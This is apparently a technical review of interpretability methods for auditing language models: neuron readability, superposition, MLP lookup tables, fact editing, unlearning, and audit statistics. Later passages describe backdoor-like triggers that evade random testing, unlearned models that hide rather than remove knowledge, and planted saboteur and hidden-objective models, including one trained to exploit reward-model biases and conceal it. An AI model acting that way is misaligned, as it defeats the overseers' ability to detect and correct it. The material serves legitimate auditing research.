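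The small activations a neuron produces when its gate is closed can matter too. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* reports that performance on grammar tests fell sharply when only the negative inputs to the nonlinear function were zeroed in a small set of neurons. Doing the same to many more neurons outside that set, to match the increase in perplexity, left grammar performance largely intact.

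### Neurons against dictionaries

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports how neurons in five models of up to 9 billion parameters performed on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for dictionaries. The table gives two of the measures for a middle layer of two models. Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier can detect properties such as sentiment from the units' activations.

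| Units | Probing accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE entries | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Neurons of a model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 | 1 | 1 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a minimal advantage. But untrained models score within 0.04 of trained ones on probing, so a near tie between neurons and SAEs on this measure is weak evidence that neurons are readable. The same problem affects the measure of absorption, where a specific entry stops a more general one from activating. Neurons score almost perfectly on it, but so do the neurons of a random model. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe many similar cases in which an interpretability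 method gives plausible explanations of a random network, and argue that findings should be tested against explicit alternatives.

Ye and colleagues also found that most features of a transcoder, a dictionary that imitates the MLP, had no similar neuron. They suspect that the transcoder creates features the model doesn't have. The transcoder could equally have found real combinations of neurons, and the overlap alone doesn't show which is true. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* has since given dictionaries some support, finding that in two embedding models, larger SAEs still recover many of the features that smaller ones find.

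A circuit gives a more demanding comparison because it tests what the units do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They scored each neuron by

(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a and a′ are its activations on the sentence and on a version with the subject's number changed, and m is the difference between the two verbs' logits. They computed the gradient with simplifications similar to those of the R-lens, then kept the top-scoring neurons and set the rest to their averages.

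On new sentences, keeping only about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the logit difference, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and a neuron used at two tokens counts as two of the 200. SAE circuits were no smaller. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no special status, when they should have used the activations before the final matrix. Arora and colleagues found that switching to these activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

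They also repeated the Dallas example and found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these groups changed the answer. So a circuit built from neurons can be small and causal without a second network or its error terms. These results don't show that a person could label each of the 200 neurons. Subject-verb agreement is also much narrower than most behaviours an auditor cares about.

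### The argument that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

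The essay also describes an experiment on InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable, but after the architecture was improved, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that unrelated concepts would share neurons when there are too few.

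For language models, Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, counting the two signs of each neuron separately as "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

Much of this difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched the neuron during training would see a single job that grew, while someone who saw only the final neuron might count two. The activation threshold also matters. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes its job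 look broader. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and treats the percentage as a rough guide.

Evidence from other image models is less favourable for reading neurons directly. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an older network, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) explain the network more completely than neurons do and are easier to understand. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that readability depends on architecture, but auditors can't assume that every network has readable neurons.

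Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models are readable. The company's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more detailed tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose MLPs are split into experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so both signs matter. Most neurons had one role or one that far outweighed the others, although some were polysemantic.

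A rise of 2.9% is modest but not negligible. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of 4.8% was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training compute. The average can also hide a rare behaviour, as it can when an auditor deletes a layer.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

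- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
- A model wrote new text from the description. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

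The second test is the most convincing because it measures whether the description preserves the neuron's effect on the model. The first is easier to pass than the accuracy figure suggests. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Among 1,000 passages, the judge will probably flag the right one and about 50 others, so only about 2% of the passages it flags are correct. The third test shows that the described concept can activate the neuron, but it doesn't rule out other concepts activating it too.

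### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap focus on what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. They decode neurons' output vectors with the J-lens and test their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The John neuron responds to both hacking tools and the Bible, which would make it polysemantic by the usual definition, but it adds the same thing in both cases.

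They also find that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which helps an auditor compare neurons at different depths. This is somewhat surprising, since the tuned lens exists partly because representations change between layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. An auditor could therefore read a fact from a group of neurons even when no single neuron holds it.

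The 1% figure depends on the lens. The J-lens captures only a small part of the residual stream's variance, so it could miss a second concept in the neuron's output vector. What a neuron represents may also depend on how strongly it activates. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector trained to steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Because the vector was trained to do this, the result doesn't show that ordinary neurons behave this way, but it does show that w and 4w can affect later layers in different ways, not just by different amounts.

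*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons in open-weight models, selecting them by both their inputs and their outputs. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. The study also used neurons to find planted behaviours.

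### A smaller share, but more neurons

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues measured in one model holds more widely. The study covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the share fell with size, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number still rose.

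| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Looking at the 286,000 neurons for a single token would take 79 hours at one second per neuron. Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 neurons is compatible with this because it covers one contrast between two verbs, while the 286,000 have to preserve the whole prediction. An auditor with a specific behaviour in mind can hope to read closer to 200 neurons, but ruling out anything unexpected means reading the larger set, which grows with the model.

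Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token, and their 7.8% figure excludes its neurons. The study found that with those neurons included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss limit. The percentage therefore depends on the selection rule, and a better rule might also lower the numbers in the table.

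In models with experts, neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router (the part that assigns tokens to experts) sends them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the tokens, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

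### Descriptions that sounded right but failed

Earlier results give reason for caution about automated descriptions of neurons. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these descriptions, sampled from the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own score. The neurons fired on 64% of the sentences written to fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the text that made them fire fitted the descriptions. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

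The original score missed these errors because it used only ten text samples per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1 text in 1,000 contains "2001", five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied. If a neuron is described as responding to years, patching in its value for another year should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons had such a role.

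The causal result is compatible with the newer findings. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread across many neurons, so changing one neuron may have no effect even if its description is accurate. The prediction errors are harder to explain away, but they concern an older model and descriptions that GPT-4 wrote without running experiments. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy, but this does not show how much has improved, because random text contains few near misses like "Thursday".

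### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

The two sides may be describing different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere. Linsefors gives four reasons, some better supported than others.

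One argument for neurons dedicated to a single feature is that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise. In 4,096 dimensions, 200 active features cause noise of 0.22. If ten successive layers each added that much independently, the noise would grow to 0.22 × √10, or 0.70. Something has to remove the noise along the way, and a dedicated neuron can do so by staying off until its input is large enough. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that a toy model that appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons relies on a noisy residual stream that mixes its inputs, so it is not a good counterexample.

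The second reason, that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, has the strongest support. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the stream would have to hold many of those meanings in overlapping directions, unless large numbers of neurons wrote the same thing. But the stream's greater need for compression doesn't rule out some superposition among the neurons.

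Linsefors also judges that correcting the errors from superposition would probably take more resources than superposition saves. No measurement in a large model settles this. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues needed few resources to remove interference when features were rare, but they had one output unit for each feature, so there was superposition in the compressed layer and none among the output units, as Linsefors expects.

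The remaining reason comes from parameter decomposition, which found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons computed more features than there are neurons, the method should have found more pieces. This evidence is direct, but it comes from a four-layer model, and the method's training favours explanations with few active pieces. Having fewer pieces than neurons also suggests that some neurons work only as part of a group, which counts against reading neurons one at a time.

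The clearest evidence against Linsefors comes from early layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* probed seven models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. In early layers, it found that combinations of a few neurons represented many features in superposition. In middle layers, it found neurons that seemed dedicated to single higher-level features. Linsefors's position therefore looks most plausible for middle layers, and an auditor should trust single neurons less in early layers than in middle ones.

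### Checking a description before relying on it

Suppose an auditor wants to search transcripts for deception using a neuron described as "the speaker is concealing something". The auditor should first collect examples of the neuron's positive and negative activations separately, then decode its output vector w for the positive ones and −w for the negative ones. If the neuron activates on concealment but promotes words about surprise parties, the description of its input is a poor guide to its role.

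The next step is to test the description's predictions in both directions, as Huang and colleagues did. The auditor writes new sentences that fit the description and counts how many activate the neuron, then collects text that activates the neuron and counts how much of it fits the description. The test sentences should also include near misses, such as a polite refusal to share a password or a detective story about a liar. A small sample can make a description look more accurate than it is, since 19 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of only 75%.

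The choice of text matters as much as its quantity. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. A description that holds on web pages but fails on jailbreaks is of little use for the transcripts an auditor most wants to check. As a control, the auditor can also score the description against randomly chosen neurons. If these mismatched pairs score well, the test is too easy. In the study by Huang and colleagues, they scored zero.

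To test whether the neuron affects the model's behaviour, the auditor can patch its activation from a deceptive transcript into an honest one, and vice versa. If this has no effect, the next step, as with a lens reading, is to change a group of neurons with similar descriptions and compare the result with changing a random group of the same size. Trying several strengths guards against the problem Hewitt describes. If the neuron predicts concealment well but changing it has no effect, the auditor should not expect ablating it to stop the deception, but can still use it to flag transcripts for review, preferably alongside a trained classifier if labelled examples exist.

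## Checking what a model has stored and whether it has been removed

An MLP is a much looser kind of table than a database. If a developer says that a model no longer knows how to write malware, an auditor who can read what neurons add to the residual stream still can't rely on looking up the records on malware and checking that they are gone. Most methods for deleting knowledge from a trained model also seem to leave a lot of it in the weights.

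### A table that blends its entries

The lookup-table account treats each MLP neuron as an entry with a key k_i and a value v_i, so for an input x the whole MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σ φ(k_i·x) v_i, over all neurons i

Here φ is the nonlinear function. *Locas* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a soft lookup table and contrasts it with attention. Attention computes its keys and values from the current text, while an MLP's are fixed weights.

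In this invented example, an MLP has three entries and uses ReLU for φ, and the model has to complete "The capital of France is". The last three columns show how much each value raises a token's logit per unit of activation.

| Pattern the key matches | Match k·x | Activation | "Paris" | "French" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about France | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A request for a capital | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
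| Text about Italy | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total added | | | 4 | 3 | 3 |

"Paris" wins, although neither active entry ranks it first. An exact table would need a separate record for the capital of France and would return nothing for a country it didn't list, whereas the soft table can combine entries. For a question about Italy, the last two entries are active and "Rome" wins 5 to 2.

Blending also causes errors that an exact table can't make. In "After leaving Italy, she moved to the capital of France", the Italy entry might match at 0.8. That adds 1.6 to the score for "Rome", bringing it to 4.6, above the 4 for "Paris". Blending also makes it hard to delete a fact cleanly. If we switch off the France entry, the model outputs "Rome" for the original question, but it also loses whatever that entry contributed to other texts about France. The request-for-a-capital entry still raises "Paris"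 by 2.

Real MLPs combine far more than three entries. Geva and colleagues, who proposed the account in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, found that a layer's top-ranked token was usually not the top-ranked token of any single entry. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, the ten most active neurons accounted for less than a quarter of the variance in an MLP's output.

Geva and colleagues found evidence that keys match recognisable patterns by having people read the passages that most strongly activated each sampled key and describe what the passages had in common. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) object that this method requires a lot of text and manual labelling, and that researchers had tried it only on small models. They also point out that the model compares a middle-layer key with a residual stream in which attention has already mixed information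 from different words, so nobody can say exactly which words the key matches.

Lu and colleagues provide a different kind of support by writing entries by hand. For a simple MLP, they add a new neuron whose key is the MLP's current input, scaled to a standard length, and whose value points in the direction that makes the correct next token more likely. For the gated MLPs of current models, they instead copy the keys of the most active existing neurons, set the values to zero and then train. This version can retain information from earlier in a book with as little as 0.02% more parameters. Adding entries is therefore a workable way to store new content, but this doesn't show that training stored the old content as neatly.

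### How much behaviour looks like lookup

If a model mostly looks things up, simple statistics of its training text should predict its output. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested this with rules based on N-grams, which are runs of N tokens. Each rule keeps some tokens of the context, drops others and lets any token stand in for the rest. It then predicts token t with probability

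R(t) = (times the pattern is followed by t) / (times the pattern occurs)

For "the tired dog", one rule uses all three words and another accepts any word in place of "tired". If the training text contains "the" followed by any word and then "dog" 200 times, and "slept" comes next in 50 of those cases, the second rule gives "slept" a probability of 25%. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules.

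For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule's most likely token matched the model's in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and in 68% on Wikipedia. Most of the TinyStories experiments used a model with 160 million parameters.

These figures overstate how predictable the model is, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. If 20 independent rules each had a 10% chance of matching the model's top token, at least one would match it 88% of the time. The real rules overlap heavily, which makes a chance match less likely, but anyone who had to choose the rule in advance would probably do worse than Nguyen did. Nguyen calls the result a description of the predictions, not an explanation. The rules also come from counts in the training text, not from the weights,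 so they don't show that the model contains a table of N-grams.

Nguyen also trained the same model five times with the data in different orders. Predictions that varied little between runs tended to fit a rule well, even when the context was rare in training. This suggests that rule-like behaviour is not limited to memorised phrases.

The evidence from arithmetic is more direct because researchers have looked at the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models add and subtract using many narrow heuristics rather than a single general procedure. Each neuron involved responds to a simple numerical pattern and promotes the answers that fit it. For 47 + 38, for example, one neuron might promote numbers between 80 and 89 and another might promote numbers ending in 5, so 85 is the only answer that both promote.

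Success on unseen cases doesn't settle whether a model relies on stored answers. There are a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and a model that adds pairs it never saw in training can't be using a table of complete sums. It could still be using a table of parts, since 100 entries cover every sum of two digits. The model would also need a procedure for combining the parts, such as carrying, which the table can't supply.

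Facts learned in only one direction are another sign of lookup. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure they named the reversal curse. A lookup table would fail the same way, because an entry's key matches A and its value promotes B, so going from B to A takes a second entry. But models easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the limitation applies only to what the weights store.

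The account is weaker when an answer takes several steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku linked Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin, each step may have been a lookup, but a lookup table alone doesn't explain how the result of one step becomes the input to the next.

Facts also rarely have an entry of their own. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall a fact through several paths. Of 18 facts they tested, 15 each took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. A database with a missing record would return nothing, but the model used its remaining entries to name another Latin American author. A wrong answer after a deletion can therefore sound confident.

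### Models built with real tables

Since early 2026, several groups have trained transformers that contain actual tables. Auditors can list the full contents of these tables. The models also show how much of an MLP's function a table can perform.

MemoryLLM goes furthest. Instead of the residual stream, every MLP receives only the embedding of the current token, h_0:

h_l = h_(l−1) + Attention_l(h_(l−1)) + MLP_l(h_0)

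The MLP's output now depends only on which token is at that position, so the model's developers can calculate each token's output once and store it. The largest version has a billion parameters, 24 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the complete table has about 3.1 million vectors.

STEM keeps more of the ordinary MLP, replacing only one of its two input projections with a table indexed by token. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) leaves the MLP unchanged and adds a set of token tables beside it, with a small router in each layer that sets how much each table contributes. DeepSeek's Engram also adds tables, but indexes them by the last few tokens instead of one.

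| Model | What the table supplies | Effect on performance | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM | Every MLP's whole output | Worse than a standard model; a hybrid version narrows the gap | Every vector the MLPs can add |
| STEM | Part of each MLP's computation | Better, according to its developers | One vector per token and layer, which they can exchange to change a fact |
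| TIDE | An extra term beside each MLP | Better, at 350 million to a billion parameters | The tables and the router's weights, but the MLPs are as opaque as before |
| Engram | An extra term in selected layers | Better than a comparable model without it, according to DeepSeek | Which short phrases retrieve which vectors, though phrases can share an entry |

The third column shows that adding a table to a transformer helps, but replacing its MLPs entirely with a table hurts. MLPs in ordinary models must therefore do something useful with context that a table of single tokens can't reproduce. The hybrid version of MemoryLLM gives some of the MLP parameters access to context again.

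Jaiswal and colleagues grouped MemoryLLM's tokens by which keys they activate, and found clusters for punctuation, personal names and places. When they reduced the MLPs' contribution to the residual stream, performance fell more on tasks that rely on recalling information than on reasoning tasks, as the lookup-table account would predict. Weakening the MLPs harmed MemoryLLM less than it harmed a standard model. The developers attribute this to the design, which disturbs the residual stream less, but a simpler explanation is that MemoryLLM's MLPs contribute less to the model's output.

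An auditor could search all 3.1 million vectors for anything suspicious, which is impossible with an ordinary MLP. But the table has only one entry per layer for "Tower", whether the text is about the Eiffel Tower or Tower Bridge. Information specific to the Eiffel Tower has to come from attention, which is as hard to interpret as in any other model.

TIDE addresses a weakness of ordinary models that matters to auditors looking for rare knowledge. A token's embedding receives a direct update only when the token appears in the training batch. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that, over 200 billion tokens of training, this happens about 1,660 times for the rarest tokens and 1.66 billion times for the most common. TIDE gives each token several vectors in separate tables, and training can update all of them whenever the token appears. With 24 tables, a billion-parameter model needs about 3 GB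 of extra disk space but hardly any more working memory.

They also argue that an ordinary MLP can't tell some tokens apart. If two inputs differ by δ and the MLP magnifies differences at most L times, its outputs differ by at most Lδ. If the correct outputs differ by C, at least one must be wrong by

(C − Lδ)/2

With δ = 0.01, L = 10 and C = 1, that is an error of 0.45. An exact table has no such limit, since it can hold unrelated values for "1847" and "1851". In a standard model with a billion parameters, the researchers found that the residual streams for such pairs stay very close through most of the layers. The argument is sound, but their measurements don't show that the model has lost the distinction between them. The distance grows again in the last few layers, which couldn't happen if the two states had become identical. The normalisation before each MLP can also magnify a small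 difference.

### Changing one fact

If a fact were an entry in a known layer, an editor could change it there. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, works on this assumption. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it takes three steps:

1. Record k*, the list of neuron activations in one middle-layer MLP at the last token of "Eiffel Tower".
2. Search for an MLP output, v*, that makes the model say "Rome" when asked where the tower is.
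3. Change the MLP's second matrix, W, so that it maps k* to v* and otherwise changes as little as possible.

The solution to the third step is

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The key in ROME is a pattern across all the MLP's neurons, and not the key of one neuron as in the earlier formula, so the method doesn't need a fact to have its own neuron.

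The formula also shows how an edit can spread. For another subject with activations k, the output changes by v* − Wk* times

k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

If the neurons are uncorrelated and equally active, and k and k* have the same length, this ratio is the cosine similarity between k and k*. A landmark with a similarity of 0.3 to the Eiffel Tower would receive 30% of the change.

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using the restoration test that Liu and colleagues later applied to the Space Needle. The test pointed to the middle-layer MLPs. In 2023, Hase and colleagues checked, fact by fact, whether the test's results predict where an edit will work, and found almost no relation. An edit could often change a fact just as well in a layer that the test had not picked out.

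This is less surprising given that every layer adds to the same sum, the residual stream, so a new contribution from any of many layers can outweigh the old ones. In the three-entry example, an extra 5 for "Rome" from any other layer makes "Rome" win by 8 to 4, while the original entries still add 4 to "Paris". A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor found where the fact was stored, and no evidence that the old fact has been removed.

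Later research suggests that location can still matter if researchers use the right criterion to find it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* compares methods for finding the parts needed to preserve an output with methods for finding a mechanism whose intermediate states are predictable. The choice strongly affected how robust the edits were, and the best targets were the parts that perform the factual lookup. Hase and colleagues' result may therefore reflect the restoration test more than the importance of location in general. The method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) works at a finer level than layers and neurons. It splits MLP vectors into features, then removes the features of an unwanted concept from the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It was only modestly more effective than earlier erasure methods.

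### Removed or only hidden

Unlearning methods try to remove a whole body of knowledge from a trained model, usually through further training. Developers often check the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. Its cybersecurity part, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 questions with four options each, so random guessing should score about 25%.

A score of exactly 25% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. If a model chooses the right option whenever it has stored the answer and picks at random otherwise, it has stored at most about 2.5% of the answers, or 50. But unlearning can stop a model from choosing the right option even when the answer is still stored, so the score alone is not strong evidence of removal.

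Shone and Dunlap tested the assumption on public models that developers had put through unlearning for WMDP-cyber. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers, rather than asking it to pick a letter. According to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right, though some of those 14 scored close to chance on the ordinary test.

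Examining the neurons helped show how the models suppress stored knowledge. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the computation, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. In others, the answer seems to form in the middle layers before later layers suppress it. Interventions inside several models returned suppressed answers to the top of the ranking. This is better evidence than the ranking alone because it shows that the models could still use the knowledge.

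The ranking test needs a control. A model with no knowledge of cybersecurity might still rank the right answer above the others because it is worded more plausibly, and this is probably true of many questions that the original model got right. The best comparison is a similar model that was never trained on the material. The test also doesn't show that the knowledge was removed from the other nine models, because it may be hidden in a way that also lowers the probability of the right text.

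Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2024, Deeb and Roger divided facts into two groups, such as the years of unrelated events, so that learning one group would not help in guessing the other. If further training on one group after unlearning brings back the other, the weights must still have contained it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a summary of their paper, reports that no technique they tested removed a significant fraction of the information. According to 凤凰网, accuracy on the group left out of the further training returned to 88% of its original level.

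Hidden knowledge can also be recovered without access to the weights. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues report a controlled Microsoft Research study in which models could pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when the researchers changed the questions. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how often unlearning usually fails.

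Removal works better when developers plan for it before training. Anthropic tested a method called GRAM that sends what a model learns about each dual-use subject to a separate module. Deleting a module removed the model's capability in that subject about as well as leaving the data out of training, without harming general performance. Restoring the deleted knowledge was also about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen the data, while an unlearning method applied after training only suppressed the knowledge. The experiments covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works in the largest models.

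If the developer tried to confine the knowledge to a module, the auditor should check whether any of it ended up elsewhere in the model, for instance because the training data was badly sorted. With ordinary unlearning, the auditor should start by assuming that the knowledge is still there. A reasonable check is to prompt the model for it in several formats, look for it in the middle layers as well as the output, and compare the results with those from the original model and from one that never learned the material. If the unlearned model is closer to the original on any of these measures, the developer has probably blocked the knowledge and not removed it. Blocking may be good enough if people can use the model only through a monitored service, but it is much less reassuring if they can download the weights.

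### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 random tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. For any large number n of tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n. A model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail 300 times a day and be consistent with this result. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

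Even this limit depends on conditions that audits often don't meet. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.06%. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 questions with 100 rewordings each, they may provide little more information than 100 independent tests, which would raise the limit to about 3%.

A stored entry that rarely activates can satisfy the limit and still be dangerous. For example, an entry might activate only when the prompt contains one particular six-digit number. Running 10,000 tests that each include a random six-digit number gives about a 1% chance of finding it, and tests without numbers will never find it. The failure rate is far below 0.03% in both cases, but someone who knows the number can cause the failure every time.

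Testing similar prompts may not help either. With ReLU, an entry adds nothing unless k·x is above zero, so a prompt that nearly matches can produce the same output as a harmless one. In other cases, a partial match activates the entry too weakly to change the answer but strongly enough for an auditor with access to the activations to notice.

An auditor can check every entry only when the list is short. In MemoryLLM, an auditor could check what the MLPs add for each of the 128,000 tokens. But there are about 16 billion possible two-token sequences, and a trigger can easily be longer. An auditor worried about such an entry needs a way to search for it, because trying more random prompts will almost never reach it.

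## Comparing the tools on planted behaviours and real models

An ordinary audit can't show which search tools work, because nobody knows what it missed. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and count how often auditors find it with each tool. The counts are good evidence about the tools but weaker evidence about how transformers compute, since a tool can outperform the others for reasons unrelated to the account it is based on.

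### How a scored audit works

Researchers train a behaviour into a model, then check that the model shows it but rarely confirms it when asked. They give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and give each group different tools. Each auditor submits a report or a list of guesses, and a grader, often another language model, marks it against the planted behaviour. The researchers measure a tool's value by how much it raises the success rate above that of auditors who can only chat with the model.

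A person can audit each model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Most recent comparisons instead use a language-model agent, which starts each run with no memory of earlier runs. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran an agent 16 times on each of 56 models, or 896 times per set of tools.

An AuditBench agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. If it picked ten at random from 50 plausible behaviours that included the right one, it would succeed 20% of the time without learning anything. An agent's gain over the chat-only agent is therefore more informative than its success rate, because both get ten guesses.

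A contest without harmless models can't show how often a tool raises a false alarm. Anthropic's exercise included two harmless models alongside three saboteurs. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But two harmless models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flagged 78% of such models would still clear both models 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

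### One hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave auditors a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Lindsey and colleagues later traced the chocolate soup example in this same model. The model had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford paper that lists 52 biases of reward models, and then learned to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it does so. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned about the biases and is exploiting them, not just find odd habits.

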